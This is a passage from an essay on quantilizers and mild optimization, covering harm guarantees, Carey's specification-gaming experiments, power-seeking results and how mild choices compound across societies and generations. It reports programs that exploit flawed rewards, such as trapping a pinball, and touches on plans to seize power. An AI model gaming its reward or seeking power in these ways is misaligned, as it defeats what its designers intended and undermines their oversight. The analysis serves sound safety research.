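Quantilizing is also the best rule that offers this guarantee. To limit every possible harm to ten times its base level, an agent must not make any action more than ten times as likely, since all the harm could come from that one action. Within this limit, it achieves the most by making the highest-ranked action ten times as likely, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens when it has included exactly the top tenth. Drawing ten actions and taking the best also stays within the limit, but it achieves less. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of ten averages 91, while a random pick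 from the top tenth averages 95.

### Deciding how mild to be

A smaller *q* raises the proxy score but weakens the guarantee. Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting *q* according to how reliable the proxy is under ordinary conditions.

Suppose a proxy's ratings of customary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. It never underrates an action, but it overrates them by *k* points on average. The top fraction *q* then has an average rating of 100 − 50*q*, and the guarantee limits the average overrating to *k*/*q*, so the average true value is at least 100 − 50*q* − *k*/*q*.

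| *q* | Optimization pressure | Average rating | Guaranteed value if *k* = 0.5 | Guaranteed value if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 50 | 49.5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 75 | 74 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 95 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 99.5 | 49.5 | −400.5 |

The guaranteed value is highest at *q* = 0.1 with the more accurate proxy and at about *q* = 0.32 with the less accurate one. Guaranteed values are worst cases, and the actual result may be much better.

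Gillen's method is more general. It represents the agent's uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible values and uses test data to limit how wrong that distribution can be. The best rule is then often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also excludes the highest-rated plans because their ratings are too uncertain.

A reader of Gillen's post worries that people will always be tempted to let an agent optimize slightly harder. Each step brings some gain and does little damage, so they may not notice they have gone too far until it is too late. Gillen agrees, but hopes that people will be less tempted to change a limit derived from the proxy's reliability than one set by hand.

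### When the guarantee fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the part that the proxy measures and a hidden part. It assumes that human demonstrations of the task have an average hidden loss of at most *k*. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

If the hidden part can be very bad but has an upper limit, the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating people or maximizing the proxy, never from anything in between. With the ratings above and *k* = 5, if the worst hidden loss is 20 points, maximizing guarantees 80 and imitation only 45. If the worst loss is 70 points, maximizing guarantees only 30, so imitation is better.

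If hidden losses and benefits are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Suppose 10% of the farmers' customary methods preserve hedges worth $900 to the neighbors, and 1% use a poison that costs them $9,000. The benefit and the harm both average $90, so the hidden cost of custom is zero. But poison saves money and hedges waste land, so the cheapest tenth of the methods may include all the poison and none of the hedges. The average cost to the neighbors is then $900 per clearance, whereas ten times the hidden cost of custom would be zero. Moderate people who drop a custom because it seems inefficient can lose benefits that nobody has listed.

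Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a pinball program can earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want. In the others, a car earns reward for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish, and a hopping robot earns reward for leaning forward. Programs that maximized the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks and performed poorly by the true standard. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better in each task.

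The comparison with plain imitation was less favorable. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than imitation on the hopping robot, but larger values of *q* brought little improvement. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball, even though pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey suggests that errors may have come from having only samples of the base distribution and from imitating the selected samples imperfectly.

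A quantilizer's safety also depends on its base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules covered by its results on power-seeking, but its quantilizers draw from a uniform distribution over the available options, which gives a plan to seize power the same weight as any other plan. Drawing at random from the top tenth gives little protection unless the base distribution already makes dangerous actions rare.

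A quantilizer with a good base distribution may also avoid Armstrong's problem. MIRI points out that handing control to a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, since people would rarely do it.

### Custom as a base distribution

Suppose each person in a society picks at random from the tenth of customary acts that best serves their own values. Each person is then a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, and custom is the base distribution.

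When each harm depends on a single person's act, quantilizing raises the expected harm at most tenfold. If 10,000 farmers each clear a field and would cause 10 fires on average by following custom, they would cause at most 100 on average by quantilizing. The tenfold limit holds for any number of farmers, and it covers harms that none of them care about, such as the deaths of beetles in the fires.

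The guarantee is much weaker for harms that require several people's acts. If two people choose independently, any pair of acts can become up to 10 × 10 = 100 times as likely. For *m* people, the limit is (1/*q*)^*m*, or 10^10 for ten people.

Suppose each of ten households on a street spends its evenings in one of ten equally common ways, one of which is heating an electric sauna. The power line fails only if all ten saunas are on at once. By custom, this happens on one evening in 10 billion. A household with *q* = 0.1 always chooses its favorite activity. As with the windmills, no household does anything unusual, but if all ten like the sauna best, the line fails every evening. A limit that lets failures become 10 billion times as frequent therefore offers no protection.

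If people have different values, the chance is smaller. The table assumes that each household's preferences are independent of the others'.

| Chance that a household likes the sauna best | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% |

When every activity is equally likely to be a household's favorite, quantilizing adds no risk compared with custom. The same is true of harms from a single act. If farmers' rankings of their methods are unrelated, a dangerous method is in the top tenth for only one farmer in ten. Those farmers use it ten times as often as custom would have them, and the others never use it, so average use stays the same. A society's moderation therefore protects it much better when its members want different things.

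The risk can grow even if only some of the acts coincide. Suppose 100 households share a well that runs dry if 20 or more of them water their lawns on the same day. By custom, each household waters independently on 2% of days, and the well runs dry about once in 80 trillion days. If quantilizing raises every household's rate to 20%, the well runs dry on 54% of days.

A single quantilizer for the whole society would avoid this. Suppose a council lists the ways the whole society might customarily behave, ranks them by total benefit, and picks at random from the top tenth. Any harm then becomes at most ten times as likely, however many people's acts it requires. But the council achieves far less. If 100 people's customary acts have independent benefits spread evenly from 0 to 100, people who quantilize separately get an average of 95 each, while the council's plans give them an average of about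 55. Both results follow because the council applies only 3.3 bits of pressure to the society's joint plan, while the 100 people together apply 332.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimization power increases, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. We can't predict which forms to expect in a society from how mildly each member optimizes, because the pressure on the joint outcome can be a hundred times higher than the pressure each member applies.

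Real people also differ from quantilizers because they sometimes do things outside custom, as the grazier who imported rabbits did. Carey proves that a strategy that gives any probability to an act outside the base distribution has no guaranteed limit on its expected harm, since the act's hidden harm can be arbitrarily large. In a society of millions, somebody does something truly new every day, even though any one person rarely does.

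People don't usually choose at random. Someone who always picks a favorite from ten equally common activities stays within the tenfold limit, but always picking the best of 1,000 equally common recipes makes that recipe 1,000 times as likely, even if cooking it looks ordinary.

### Mild choices that repeat

The same multiplication occurs when one agent acts many times, because a harm that requires ten successive acts can become 10^10 times as likely. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Gillen suggests applying *q* to the whole plan, so that when later acts depend on earlier ones, the agent would quantilize over combinations of acts. A reader doubts this will be easy in practice, because a plan made up entirely of common acts may itself be extremely uncommon, and few plans split neatly into independent parts.

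A society adds another kind of repetition, because what people do today becomes tomorrow's custom. Suppose each generation chooses from the better half of what the previous one did, and every generation ranks acts the same way. After 20 generations, people choose from the top 1/2^20 of the original customs, about one in a million. Each generation applies 1 bit of selection, which at most doubles any expected harm, but together they apply 20 bits.

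If a harmful practice makes up the top 1 in 10,000 of the original customs, about 10% of people follow it after 10 generations, 82% after 13, and everyone after 14. Unlike the competition among cafés, this process doesn't require anyone to fail or grow faster than others.

Some computer programs use this kind of repetition as a powerful search method. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) analyzes one such method, which repeatedly evaluates proposed solutions and adjusts the distribution from which it draws them.

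Mild choices add up in this way only if the base distribution moves and the ranking stays much the same. If every generation returned to its ancestors' customs and picked from the better half of those customs, no harm would more than double. If each generation ranked acts by a new and unrelated standard, the surviving acts would still be one in a million, but selection would have put only 1 bit of pressure on each standard. Changing tastes thus make a society less likely to pursue one proxy to an extreme. An engineer can keep a quantilizer's base distribution fixed, but a society has only weak ways to do this, such as constitutions and old books.

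### When neighbors set the standard

Even satisficers can become demanding if their thresholds depend on other people. Simon's house seller has settled on an acceptance price "at that time", and he might raise it after hearing what the house next door sold for.

Suppose the scores of available jobs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the first year, people take the first job they find with a score of at least 50, so their average is 75. From then on, everyone wants to do at least as well as their neighbors did on average the year before. In the second year they therefore accept only jobs with a score of 75 or more, and the average rises to 87.5. The share of acceptable jobs halves each year, falling to one in 1,024 in the tenth year and about one in a million in the twentieth, even though nobody ever asks for more than the previous year's average.

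The process stops early if people are content with 80% of their neighbors' average. The threshold then settles at about 67, and a third of all jobs remain acceptable.

The effort of searching also limits it. If looking at one more job takes effort equivalent to half a point, holding out for more than 90 isn't worthwhile. Someone with an offer of 90 has a 10% chance of finding a better one, with an average gain of 5 points, so the expected gain from one more look is half a point. If everyone searches until they find an offer of at least 90, they behave like quantilizers with *q* = 0.1.

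But they are moderate only because searching takes effort. If a new technology cuts that effort to a hundredth, they do best to hold out for 99, which only one job in 100 reaches, and the pressure doubles from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. Simon's argument for satisficing also rests on people's limited ability to gather information and calculate. People's moderation under such limits is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave with much better tools. Someone who doesn't want more than enough, however, has a reason to stop even when searching takes no effort.

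### Rivals as a brake

Rivals might hold back even an agent that wants to maximize. Carlsmith doubted that limiting agents to, say, 90% of what they could otherwise achieve would help, because an agent's best result always depends on its options.

The earlier example, in which happiness and beauty compete for 20 units of resources, makes the doubt more precise. A society that pursues only happiness reaches 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If rivals take about a quarter of its resources, it reaches 3.8 units of happiness, or 90% as much, but still produces no beauty, because it uses everything it has left for happiness. If it instead keeps all its resources and voluntarily stops at 3.8, it has enough left for about 2.5 units of beauty. Both societies reach 90% of the same maximum, but only the one that stops voluntarily leaves resources for anything else. It may not use them for beauty, since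 its threshold concerns only happiness.

Rivals can do more good if they limit how many plans an agent can compare. If competition leaves it time to compare only 8 plans instead of 1,024, the optimization pressure falls from 10 bits to 3. Rivals can also block particular acts. A farmer whose neighbor can sue him will avoid methods that might burn down the neighbor's barn, however cheap they are. This protects features that somebody with power cares about, but not those that only outsiders value.

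Carlsmith also mentions the intuition that agents in a multipolar world "rub up against each other" in some healthier way, rather than simply dividing everything up. He thinks the idea deserves more study, but doesn't see why it would make the future better for someone whose values none of the agents share.

It is also unclear who should want less optimization. Carlsmith asks how a less optimized future could be desirable, since "less optimized" seems to mean "worse", apart from considerations like moral uncertainty. Less optimization is worse for an agent whose target is exactly what it wants. If *k* is zero in the table above, the smallest *q* always gives the best result.

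An outsider who judges a distant civilization has a different reason to prefer mildness. If the civilization's customs do little harm by the outsider's standard, mild choices that don't combine or build on one another will keep the harm within a known multiple of that small amount. But if the civilization customarily mistreats billions of animals, a limit of ten times the usual harm isn't reassuring, and even perfect imitation of custom continues the mistreatment. The outsider should then hope for the civilization to depart from its customs, and for somebody with power to care about the animals.
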